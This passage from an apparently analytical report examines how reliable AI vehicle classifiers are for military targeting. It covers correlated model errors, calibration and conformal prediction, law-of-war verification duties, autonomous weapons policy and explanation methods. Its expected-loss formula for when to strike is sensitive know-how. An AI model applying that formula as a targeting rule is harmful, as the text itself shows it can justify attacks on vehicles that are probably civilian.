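Among the 244 flagged vehicles, the odds that any one is a launcher are 45 to 199. A check multiplies those odds by the rate at which it confirms launchers divided by the rate at which it confirms other vehicles. If the two programs' errors are independent, that ratio is 0.90 / 0.02, or 45. If the second program repeats half of the first program's false positives, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.50, or 1.8. If it repeats 90% of them, the ratio is 1 and the check adds nothing. Two programs that look equally good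 in their own tests can therefore differ by a factor of 25 or more in how much they multiply the odds, depending on what they are checking.

Programs that process the same data tend to share errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten quite different classifier designs on images that record many wavelengths of light at each point. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two designs' errors was 0.47, and 0.54 among the four best. In one run, all ten designs misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all from two categories, so in such a case even unanimous agreement among the programs does not protect against error.

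Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found something similar when 17 vision-language models answered questions about pictures. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, depending on the test, the most accurate model was right and the majority was wrong. Models from the same family shared the most errors, with a correlation of 0.67 between their results. The correlation between different families was still 0.53, so buying the second program from another company would reduce shared errors less than one might hope.

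Text-only models show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another. More accurate models did so more often. Results were more mixed in the image tests of *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), where two similar neural networks shared many errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Measuring how much two programs' errors overlap requires testing that pair on pictures like those they will process.

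Radar classifiers trained on the same image collection are poor checks on one another. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicles in the MSTAR radar images and trained two networks on what was left. ConvNeXt, first trained on ordinary photographs, identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, and SARATR-X, first trained on radar images, did so 79% of the time. Guessing would give 10%. Shaya didn't measure whether the two networks fail on the same images, but since both can rely on the ground around the vehicle, a change of ground could mislead both.

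Corroboration has to come from a source that would probably not repeat the classifier's mistake. For the truck carrying drainage pipes, a second camera is a weak check because the pipes look like tubes from most angles. A patrol's report or a delivery record is much stronger. Different sensors can still fail together if somebody has built a metal decoy to fool both a camera and a radar. Records that seem separate may also have the same origin. If an analyst finds the truck on a list of suspect vehicles that a colleague compiled from the classifier's earlier alerts, the match adds no evidence.

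### The probability needed to act

A commander who has an 18% or a 91% chance that a vehicle is a launcher still has to decide what to do. A simple rule follows from comparing expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, L_wrong the loss from attacking a harmless vehicle and L_miss the loss from letting a launcher go. On average, attacking costs (1 − *p*) × L_wrong and holding fire costs *p* × L_miss. Attacking has the lower expected loss only if (1 − *p*) × L_wrong is less than *p* × L_miss, which rearranges to:

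*p* > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

If the commander judges a wrongful attack to be 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. Two independent checks give a probability of 91%, which is below the threshold. A third with the same error rates would raise it to 99.8%. After a single check, when the probability is 18%, the rule favours attacking only if missing a launcher is more than 4.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless vehicle.

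The rule compares only attacking and letting the target go, but often the best option is to keep watching. Suppose the loss is 19 for attacking a truck that isn't a real target and 1 for letting a real one go. If the probability that the truck is a real target is 0.91, attacking has an expected loss of about 1.7 and letting it go about 0.9. If following the truck for another hour has an expected loss of only 0.3, including the risk that it fires or escapes in the meantime, the commander should wait.

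The losses are judgements, and they change from case to case. Missing a launcher that is about to fire on a town is a greater loss than missing one heading for a repair shop, and an attack in a market can kill many more people than one on an empty road. The harm of a wrongful attack also falls on the driver and his family, who have no part in setting the numbers.

At the 2026 Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, a precision of 95% would still mean about 17 strikes a day on something other than a real target. Nobody has published the actual precision.

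The formula doesn't account for legal limits. Setting L_miss at 99 times L_wrong gives a threshold of 0.01, which permits attacks on vehicles that are almost certainly civilian. A rusting launcher outside a museum would also pass, with *p* close to 1. The law of war forbids directing attacks at civilians whatever the expected gain, and it has its own standards for how sure an attacker must be. The rule can't make an unlawful attack lawful, though it can give a commander a reason not to carry out a lawful one.

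### Calibration

The rule requires a probability, and a confidence score can serve as one only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match its accuracy. Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting labels into groups by score, finding the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. If half the labels have an average score of 0.9 but only 70% are right, and the other half have an average score of 0.6 and 60% are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.1.

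The simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides the raw numbers by a constant before softmax turns them into scores. Engineers choose the constant that best fits a set of known cases. In the earlier example of a truck with raw numbers of 4, 2, 1 and 0, dividing by 2 lowers the score for "truck" from 0.83 to 0.58 and leaves the label unchanged.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. Before scaling, ConvNeXt's scores were too low, as were those of the two other recent classifiers tested. Older classifiers usually gave scores that were too high.

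Calibration describes many labels taken together, on a particular mix of images. A program that gives every vehicle on the road a 0.5% chance of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated, but it's useless because it can't tell launchers from other vehicles. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If engineers calibrate the launcher classifier on the test set that is half launchers, an alert can correctly have a score of 0.98. On the road with 50 launchers, the same alert is right 18% of the time, even though the detection and false-positive rates haven't changed. Engineers can correct the score if they know the new base rate.

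Changes in the images themselves are harder to correct for. Hekler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with 19 types of damage at five levels of severity. At the highest level, temperature scaling with the constant that suited clean images increased the calibration error of a classifier called EVA by 0.034.

In the same experiments, the calibration error of the three recent classifiers fell on the new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered to repeat ImageNet, while that of the older ones rose. This was partly luck, because the recent classifiers' scores started out too low and unfamiliar pictures tend to push scores up relative to accuracy. The advantage didn't carry over to four sets of medical images, where the type of network mattered more than its generation.

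Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, none of which involved identifying military vehicles, and tested them on data from other hospitals, scanners or places. Classifiers built on large pretrained models stayed better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging the scores of three models helped further. For a single model, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, also helped. But improving calibration on unfamiliar data often made it worse on familiar data, so somebody has to choose which to favour.

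### Declining to answer

Software can also abstain when its score is too low, giving no label and passing the case to a person. The theory goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work, which *Know When to Abstain* (2025) cites as one of the field's foundations.

A classifier that abstains on low-scoring cases can come with a statistical guarantee about the accuracy of the labels it does give. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a procedure that uses cases with known labels to choose a score threshold. With a probability that the user sets in advance, the labels above that threshold will be at least as accurate as the user requires. A stricter threshold leaves fewer known cases above it, and eventually too few to support the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the known ones.

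When new data differ from the training data, a classifier's scores may no longer separate easy cases from hard ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested this on artificial data and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, classifiers that could abstain became "over-confidently wrong" about the cases they kept. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not fix this, because abstention depends mostly on how the scores rank the cases.

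A radar classifier can misidentify a vehicle seen from an unfamiliar angle instead of leaving it unlabeled. Shaya trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, 30 of them seen from both a shallow and a steep angle and 10 from the shallow angle only. When tested on steep images of those 10 types, taken 45 degrees from their nearest training images, the network named just 9% correctly and labeled nearly 90% as one of the other 30 types. When trained without any steep images, it had named the vehicles correctly 22% of the time, so adding steep images of the other 30 types made it worse at recognizing these 10.

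Shaya describes the wrong labels as confident, but the experiment recorded only the labels, not the scores. The proposed remedy doesn't depend on scores. The radar operator always knows the angle, so the software can compare it with the angles in the library for each type of vehicle and send the image to an analyst when the difference is large.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a simple version, engineers take 99 pictures with known labels and record the score the classifier gives each picture's correct label. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cut-off. For a new picture, the software lists every label that scores at or above the cut-off.

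If the cut-off is 0.10, the truck from the earlier example gets the set "truck or bus", because those labels scored 0.83 and 0.11. Asking for 99% might lower the cut-off to 0.03 and so add "rocket launcher", which scored 0.04. The analyst can read a longer list as a sign that the classifier is less certain.

The 90% holds whatever the classifier's quality, as long as the new pictures come from the same source and mix as the 99. It is an average over all pictures, though, so the rate for a rare category can be much lower. On the road with 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, sets that never included "rocket launcher" could still contain the right label 99.5% of the time. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with skin images. Sets that met the overall target contained the right label too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than necessary for common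 moles. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, found that a version of the method designed to keep the sets short did so, but increased the differences between categories in how often the sets contained the right label.

Conformal prediction gives no specific guarantee for sets that contain just one label, even though these look like firm answers. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that with two categories, software could meet a 90% target by listing both categories for 90% of the pictures and giving one wrong label for the other 10%. An analyst who acted only on the single labels would then be wrong every time. They recommend abstention methods for picking out reliable labels.

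The guarantee also fails when conditions change. In the same study, the sets missed their coverage target on tissue images from new hospitals, and also when the researchers changed only the proportion of images showing tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee. Of the three versions that Fillioux and colleagues compared, the one most robust to distribution shift produced longer lists of labels. On satellite images, *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) found sets whose coverage exceeded 90% overall but fell below that in the worst of the regions tested.

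Some versions of conformal prediction allow for some distribution shift, but the user must know a limit on how large the shift could be (*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2026). An armed force entering a new area is unlikely to know that limit.

The same work calculates that a user needs at least 299 known cases to be 95% confident that the sets contain the right label at least 99% of the time, and at least 2,995 for 99.9%. The same assurance at the 99% level for launchers in particular would take at least 299 confirmed launchers. The road in the example has only 50, so the engineers would have to find the rest elsewhere, where conditions may differ.

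## What must be established before an attack under the law of war?

Suppose two independent checks indicate a 91% chance that a flagged vehicle is a rocket launcher. Whether a commander may attack it depends on the law of war, mainly Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol sets out what the people planning an attack must check and what they must assume if they remain unsure, but it doesn't set a minimum probability for attacking.

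### Verifying the target

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it does not have special protection of the kind given to hospitals, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack. Lawyers call this the duty of target verification. Sari notes that it is also customary law, so it binds countries such as the United States that never ratified the Protocol.

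An object is a military objective under Article 52(2) only if it passes two tests. It must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher contributes by its nature, but an ordinary truck usually contributes only through its use, which can change within an hour.

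The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front. The enemy may attack the vehicle while it is being used this way. Once the soldiers have got out and the owner is driving home, it is a civilian object again, although it looks the same from above.

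A person's protection can also change. Attackers may target enemy soldiers, but not those who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A camera would record the same theft whether a civilian stole weapons from a military base to sell them or to help the enemy, but the ICRC points out that the civilian loses protection only in the second case.

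The duty applies to the particular person or object under attack. Sari writes that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the thing a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a lorry. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach. In a case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence could not rely on a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific targets and found none. In a later case, appeal judges refused to accept that the general character of the zones where attacks took place made those attacks lawful.

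Under Britain's military manual, which Sari quotes, responsibility for these checks falls on anyone with some discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative.

The Protocol forbids attacking even a verified launcher if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers therefore need to identify both the launcher and what is around it.

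### What "feasible" means

Britain, Canada, Germany and several other states declared when they ratified the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. According to Sari, the military circumstances include the danger to soldiers sent to take a closer look and the competing demands on a limited number of drones.

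One draft of the rule would have required planners to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. Britain objected that this imposed an unrealistic, absolute obligation, and states compromised on a duty to make an effort rather than guarantee a result. If an air force destroys a truck carrying drainage pipes because it mistook them for rockets, the mistake alone doesn't prove a breach; that depends on what the planners did to verify the target. A commander who fires on suspicion alone breaks the law even if the truck turns out to be full of rockets.

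How much an attacker must do before an attack depends partly on the means available, so an army that can consult dozens of data feeds on one screen must do more than a militia with binoculars. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the technical means they have. The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, goes further, arguing that states must develop such capabilities in line with their resources.

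Better software can also make more checks feasible. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, several targeting experts hoped that systems might automatically compare a proposed target with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A force that had such a tool would struggle to argue that running it before a planned strike was not feasible.

Courts assess the decision on the information available when the commander made it. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, appeal judges asked whether an attacker in the same circumstances could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing to military action, which is often called the reasonable-commander test. Britain has declared that commanders must assess information from all sources reasonably available to them, so not having opened an easily accessible file is a poor defence.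 By the same reasoning, someone using the launcher classifier would have to consider its test results and how rare launchers are on the road.

### How much doubt is too much?

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house or a school. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using one for military action, they must presume that it isn't.

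This presumption covers an ordinary truck but not a tank. Its wording fits less well when an analyst can't tell whether a vehicle is a truck or a launcher, because the doubt is about what the object is. The duty to verify then has to provide most of the protection.

Neither article says how much doubt triggers the presumption. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol held that even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information. Sari reports that this standard is widely rejected as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. National positions vary:

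| Country | How sure must an attacker be? |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

Only Norway's standard translates easily into a number, which is more than 50%. The vehicle that the classifier has flagged once has an 18% chance of being a launcher, so it does not meet that standard. The vehicle that has also passed a second independent check meets it at 91%, although about one in eleven such vehicles is harmless. Nobody can say whether a 9% chance of error counts as "substantial" doubt or is compatible with "reasonable certainty".

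Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold. Following the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, he argues that the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk that misidentification poses. As in the comparison of expected losses, the attacker needs less certainty when the launcher is more valuable, so a truck driver has less protection.

A commander can also be sure enough about a target without having checked it enough. If a drone could follow the 91% vehicle for another hour without risk or significant delay, a commander who fired immediately might meet Norway's standard but not have done everything feasible to verify the target.

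The United States long rejected the presumption of civilian status. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no such presumption for people or objects. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective.

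The revision changed what American commanders must assume at the start, but it set no standard for how strongly the information must point to a military objective to overcome that assumption. According to Sari, who uses the 2023 edition, the manual does rule out treating someone as a target solely because he is a man of military age. The first precaution the manual lists is to review how accurate and reliable the supporting information is.

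### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the thing in the sights is the one the evidence concerns. He calls this last step individuation.

Denmark's military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. For a suspected rocket truck, these might include drone video, intercepted radio messages and a patrol's report. Sources that err independently are less likely to all be wrong at once than sources that tend to make the same errors.

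Assessing reliability means asking how old the information is, where it came from and whether the enemy might have planted it. A legal adviser can then help decide whether a truck that is carrying rockets and worth destroying today meets the definition of a military objective.

Individuation, or establishing which particular object the evidence describes, is easy to overlook. A patrol may have watched soldiers load rockets onto a green truck at dawn. If six green trucks are on the road at noon, the patrol's report doesn't justify firing at any of them until somebody works out which one the patrol saw.

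In NATO's procedure, reviewers usually make the legal decision at headquarters from a file about the target, and the strike may follow weeks later. Sari therefore argues that the duty continues until the attack. Britain's manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that ceases to be a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not complete its verification. If the preliminary findings about the school in Minab are correct, a failure of this kind occurred there.

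The final "positive identification" does not always correct an earlier mistake. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, whom Sari cites, observes that operators can sometimes formally obtain positive identification from a single intelligence source that doesn't show whether the object is a lawful target.

### Harpy and SPICE-250

People do some of this work before they activate an autonomous weapon, and the weapon does the rest. Sari examines two ways of dividing the work, each modelled on a real Israeli weapon.

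Harpy is a drone that carries an explosive warhead and attacks air-defence radars. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It flies to an area they have chosen, circles while listening for radar signals, compares each signal with a stored library, and dives on any radar whose signal matches. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy breaks off the attack.

Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, build the library and set how close a match must be. In Sari's account, the weapon then gathers some of the information, assesses its reliability and singles out the target. He considers the weapon's share of the work modest because it detects the same signal that people used to define the target and strikes as soon as it confirms a match. His argument is persuasive about identification, but a radar signal carries no information about who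 is standing beside the antenna, so even a perfect match can't establish that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable.

SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that uses a camera and software to recognise its target. In normal use, a person chooses the type of target and assigns a specific target to each bomb. Its manufacturer, Rafael, has said it may add a feature that automatically selects a second target when the bomb can't find the first. Sari extends the idea to a weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, classifies what it finds, ranks the candidates and tracks the chosen vehicle until impact.

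People still choose the categories of target for this weapon, but much more depends on the software. The weapon recognises vehicles by learned visual features, which only stand in for the legal category. As the tests on radar images showed, a classifier can learn to rely on the ground around a vehicle instead of the vehicle. The weapon must also track the selected vehicle until impact, even in traffic or through smoke. Sari warns that if the software adjusted its own target features or thresholds, it would become hard to tell whether the weapon was still applying people's legal decision or making a new one.

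### Does the duty end when a person activates the weapon?

The ICRC maintains that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody has to approve an autonomous weapon's individual strikes, people must do so before they activate the weapon. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. Users must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the weapon's area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

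Users can do this only if they keep the range of possible strikes small. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that limits where and for how long autonomous weapons may operate, keeps them away from civilians and requires a person to be able to intervene. The treaty would also restrict their targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC warns that an autonomous weapon sent after converted utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

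The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one preparing to shoulder it can look alike to a sensor, but only the second may lawfully be attacked. People express surrender in many ways, and states disagree on whether a white flag signals surrender or a wish to negotiate.

Sari argues that the ICRC is wrong to place the duty of verification at activation. The duty concerns a specific target, and a weapon that chooses its own targets has not yet selected one at that point, so the duty must continue until it does. If only people could carry out the duty, he reasons, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself doesn't draw. He instead reads Article 57 as placing the duty on people without preventing them from using a machine to carry out the steps. On this reading, a weapon that holds fire whenever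 its confidence falls below a suitable level would be applying the presumption of civilian status.

A person can sometimes complete verification before activating a weapon. Suppose a navy has closed off a stretch of sea and confirmed that it contains three enemy warships and nothing else. An operator who activates a weapon there has in effect verified whichever ship it hits, because the navy has already checked every possible target. The ICRC's proposed limits are meant to produce situations like this. The verification holds at least until another vessel, such as a fishing boat, enters the area.

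The ICRC's requirement that users "ensure" every possible strike is lawful comes close to the absolute wording that states rejected in the 1970s. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out any weapon with an error rate above zero. The ICRC softens it by referring to foreseeable changes and, in its treaty proposals, to a user who is "reasonably satisfied", but users still have to decide how much risk of error is acceptable.

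Sari is stricter than the ICRC about when a target must be verified, but more permissive about who or what may verify it. Harpy can search for about two and a half hours. The ICRC expects Harpy's user to have judged every possible strike before launch, while Sari holds that somebody or something must still verify the target at the end of the search.

Sari's proposal to rely on a confidence threshold is the weakest part of his case. Confidence scores can differ greatly from accuracy, so holding fire below 0.95 protects civilians only if someone has shown how often the system is right at that score in the place where it is used. Sari accepts that the threshold must be one a reasonable commander would adopt, so his legal argument still holds, but it depends on test evidence that armed forces seldom publish.

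A score for an object's type also doesn't measure doubt about how the object is used, which Article 52(3) addresses. This supports the ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

Sari's reasoning also applies to the judgement about excessive harm to civilians, since nobody can weigh the harm from a strike before knowing where it will land. He describes three options. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person, which slows the attack. It can assess the harm itself, which he considers beyond current systems. Or it can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its usefulness. This last option would also require the weapon to recognise civilians and their property, another classification task with its own errors.

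Both positions would forbid sending a weapon to attack every vehicle that the launcher classifier flags on the road, since most of those vehicles would be harmless. For the ICRC, such an attack would be indiscriminate because users could expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. For Sari, the machine could not verify its targets well enough. They would disagree about a far more accurate weapon aimed at trucks that become targets through their use. The ICRC would ban it by treaty, while Sari would ask for proof that it could verify its targets well enough.

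Sari adds that, other things being equal, people must verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than a machine can. He makes an exception where the disadvantage of the delay would clearly outweigh the added protection. Armed forces automate targeting largely to save time, so they could invoke that exception often. How narrow it remained would depend on how honestly they weighed the value of a quick strike against the danger to people nearby.

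### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each strike. The January 2023 version requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners want a stronger requirement, meaningful human control. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that a person is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which commanders could change without breaching the directive's wording.

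The US military also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so this account relies on Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it. They report that a new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. The chapter also says the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems.

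Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. The chapter on the future sets out a direction, so it does not authorise a particular weapon or change the duty to verify targets. A person who only monitors would still need enough time and information to stop a bad strike.

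The doctrine also suggests that AI could corroborate each platform's data by comparing it with data from other platforms. That would help only if the platforms' errors were largely independent.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year afterwards. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The update could radically change the American approach, according to the summary, which was written before the update's contents were known.

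The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gives the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing national-security AI. Those methods could be as important as the new directive for verification, because commanders need test results to judge how reliable a label is.

### The UN weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules. Its text of 5 June 2026, which Sari analyses, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. It excludes weapons when the people planning the attack have already determined the specific target or group of targets.

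Some delegations worried that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. Others feared that a narrow one would leave loopholes, for example by excluding a system because a person mechanically approves everything it proposes.

The June text calls for human judgement and control but does not require constant, direct control. It also refers to the "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out this phrase could mean that people must make every legal assessment themselves, as the ICRC believes, or only that a person must answer for the assessments. Several delegations objected that the notion of human judgement and control was too vague and did not clearly reflect existing law.

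In July the group produced a draft report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It would also require that weapons be tested in realistic and varied conditions and that their operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

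The ICRC objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and that the drafters had removed a provision limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Without that provision, the draft would not have excluded weapons that target trucks, which are the hardest case for verification.

According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, the experts reached consensus on elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. That question went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. The conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form.

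Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 95 countries that supported one at the conference. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments disagree about whether new obligations are necessary or the existing law of war is adequate.

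Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and requires verification, whatever the weapon. Its weakness is that states can agree on those duties and still disagree about which parts of verification a machine may perform, as Sari and the ICRC do. A new instrument could settle that, but the June text did not list the tasks that people must perform themselves.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The convention works by consensus, so a single country could block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as an alternative. States can start negotiations there by majority vote, but the resulting treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

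## Can the system justify its own output?

The draft rules that UN experts produced in July 2026 would require autonomous weapons to be explainable. Software can already give an analyst several kinds of explanation for a label: a heat map of the pixels that influenced the label, similar pictures from the training data, a list of features such as "tracks, turret, barrel", or a paragraph from a language model. An explanation can help justify an attack only if it is true and adds information about the vehicle beyond the label.

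*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four published definitions of an explanation. All four depend on whether the information helps its audience understand something, and none mentions whether it is correct. A false account that an analyst finds clear could therefore arguably count as an explanation. Leue and colleagues propose building correctness into their own unified definitions.

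*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes explanations that come from the process behind an output from post-hoc rationalisations, which an outside observer could have made up by watching the outputs. A rationalisation can fit every output so far but have little to do with how the software produced them, and the user may be unable to tell. A completely accurate explanation can also be useless if nobody can understand it, as with a printout of every internal number in a neural network.

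### Heat maps

The simplest way to make a heat map, also called a saliency map, is to cover one patch of the image at a time and run the classifier again. If covering the drainage pipes lowers the score for "rocket launcher" from 0.93 to 0.10, the software colours the pipes red. Faster methods work backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets brighter.

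Both methods show which pixels influenced the classifier but not how it used them. If the pipes are highlighted in red, the classifier could be responding to round openings, parallel lines or the shine of metal. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, shows a photograph of a husky with two heat maps. The maps look much the same, although one explains the label "Siberian husky" and the other explains the label "transverse flute".

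A map can also leave out the features that matter most. Suppose a classifier outputs "rocket launcher" if it detects either tubes or a launch rail, and a vehicle has both. Covering either one leaves the score at 0.93 because the other is still visible, so a map made by covering one patch at a time would colour neither.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a classifier has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until it could no longer recognise anything. A map that explains the classifier's output should change greatly when this happens. Maps from the plain gradient method did, as did those from Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses the network's later layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the researchers scrambled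 the upper layers. They still traced the object's outline, much as a simple edge-detecting filter would, so they looked sensible even though the classifier no longer worked.

Passing this test shows that a map depends on the classifier's training, but not that it highlights the right pixels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that, for networks of ordinary flexibility, several popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature. They found that it often works better to define the exact question and run the model repeatedly to answer it. The engineer who blanks out the pipes and checks the score is doing this.

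Heat maps are more useful to developers than to an analyst assessing a single truck. When heat maps from many images show a pattern, such as radar classifiers relying on the ground around armoured vehicles, engineers have a reason to collect new training data.

### Similar training pictures

A classifier converts each picture into a long list of numbers before it computes any scores. Software can compare the list for a new picture with the lists for all the training pictures and display the closest matches. For the truck carrying drainage pipes, the closest matches might be five trucks with tubes on the back, all labelled "rocket launcher".

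The matches show which pictures the classifier treats as similar, and they can also expose a fault in the training data. If the analyst asks for more matches and finds that the data contains no trucks carrying pipes, the classifier never had a chance to learn the difference. Sheh and Monteath argue that explanation tools mostly neglect how training produced a mistake. They point out that if a military system labelled a turtle as a weapon, the people in charge would want to know how training led to the mistake, because that could suggest where it would happen again.

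Every picture has a closest match in the training data, even if the match is poor. Suppose launchers in the training data usually lie within a distance of 3 of each other, and a combine harvester's closest match is a tank at a distance of 40. If the screen shows the tank but not the distance, the analyst can't tell that the harvester resembles nothing in the training data.

The classifier's measure of similarity may also differ from the analyst's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *This Looks Like That*, built a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with typical patches from its training pictures and computes the label from those comparisons. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, showed that changes too small for a person to notice could alter which patches the network matched, and that ordinary JPEG compression could also affect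 the comparisons. A person looking at two matched patches would assume that a wing or a beak explained the match, but that assumption might be wrong.

### Tracks, turret, barrel

Rudin would address the weakness of heat maps by building models that people can follow instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Her best evidence comes from tables of data, where a short list of rules about age and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use. There is less evidence for images, where individual pixels mean nothing to a person.

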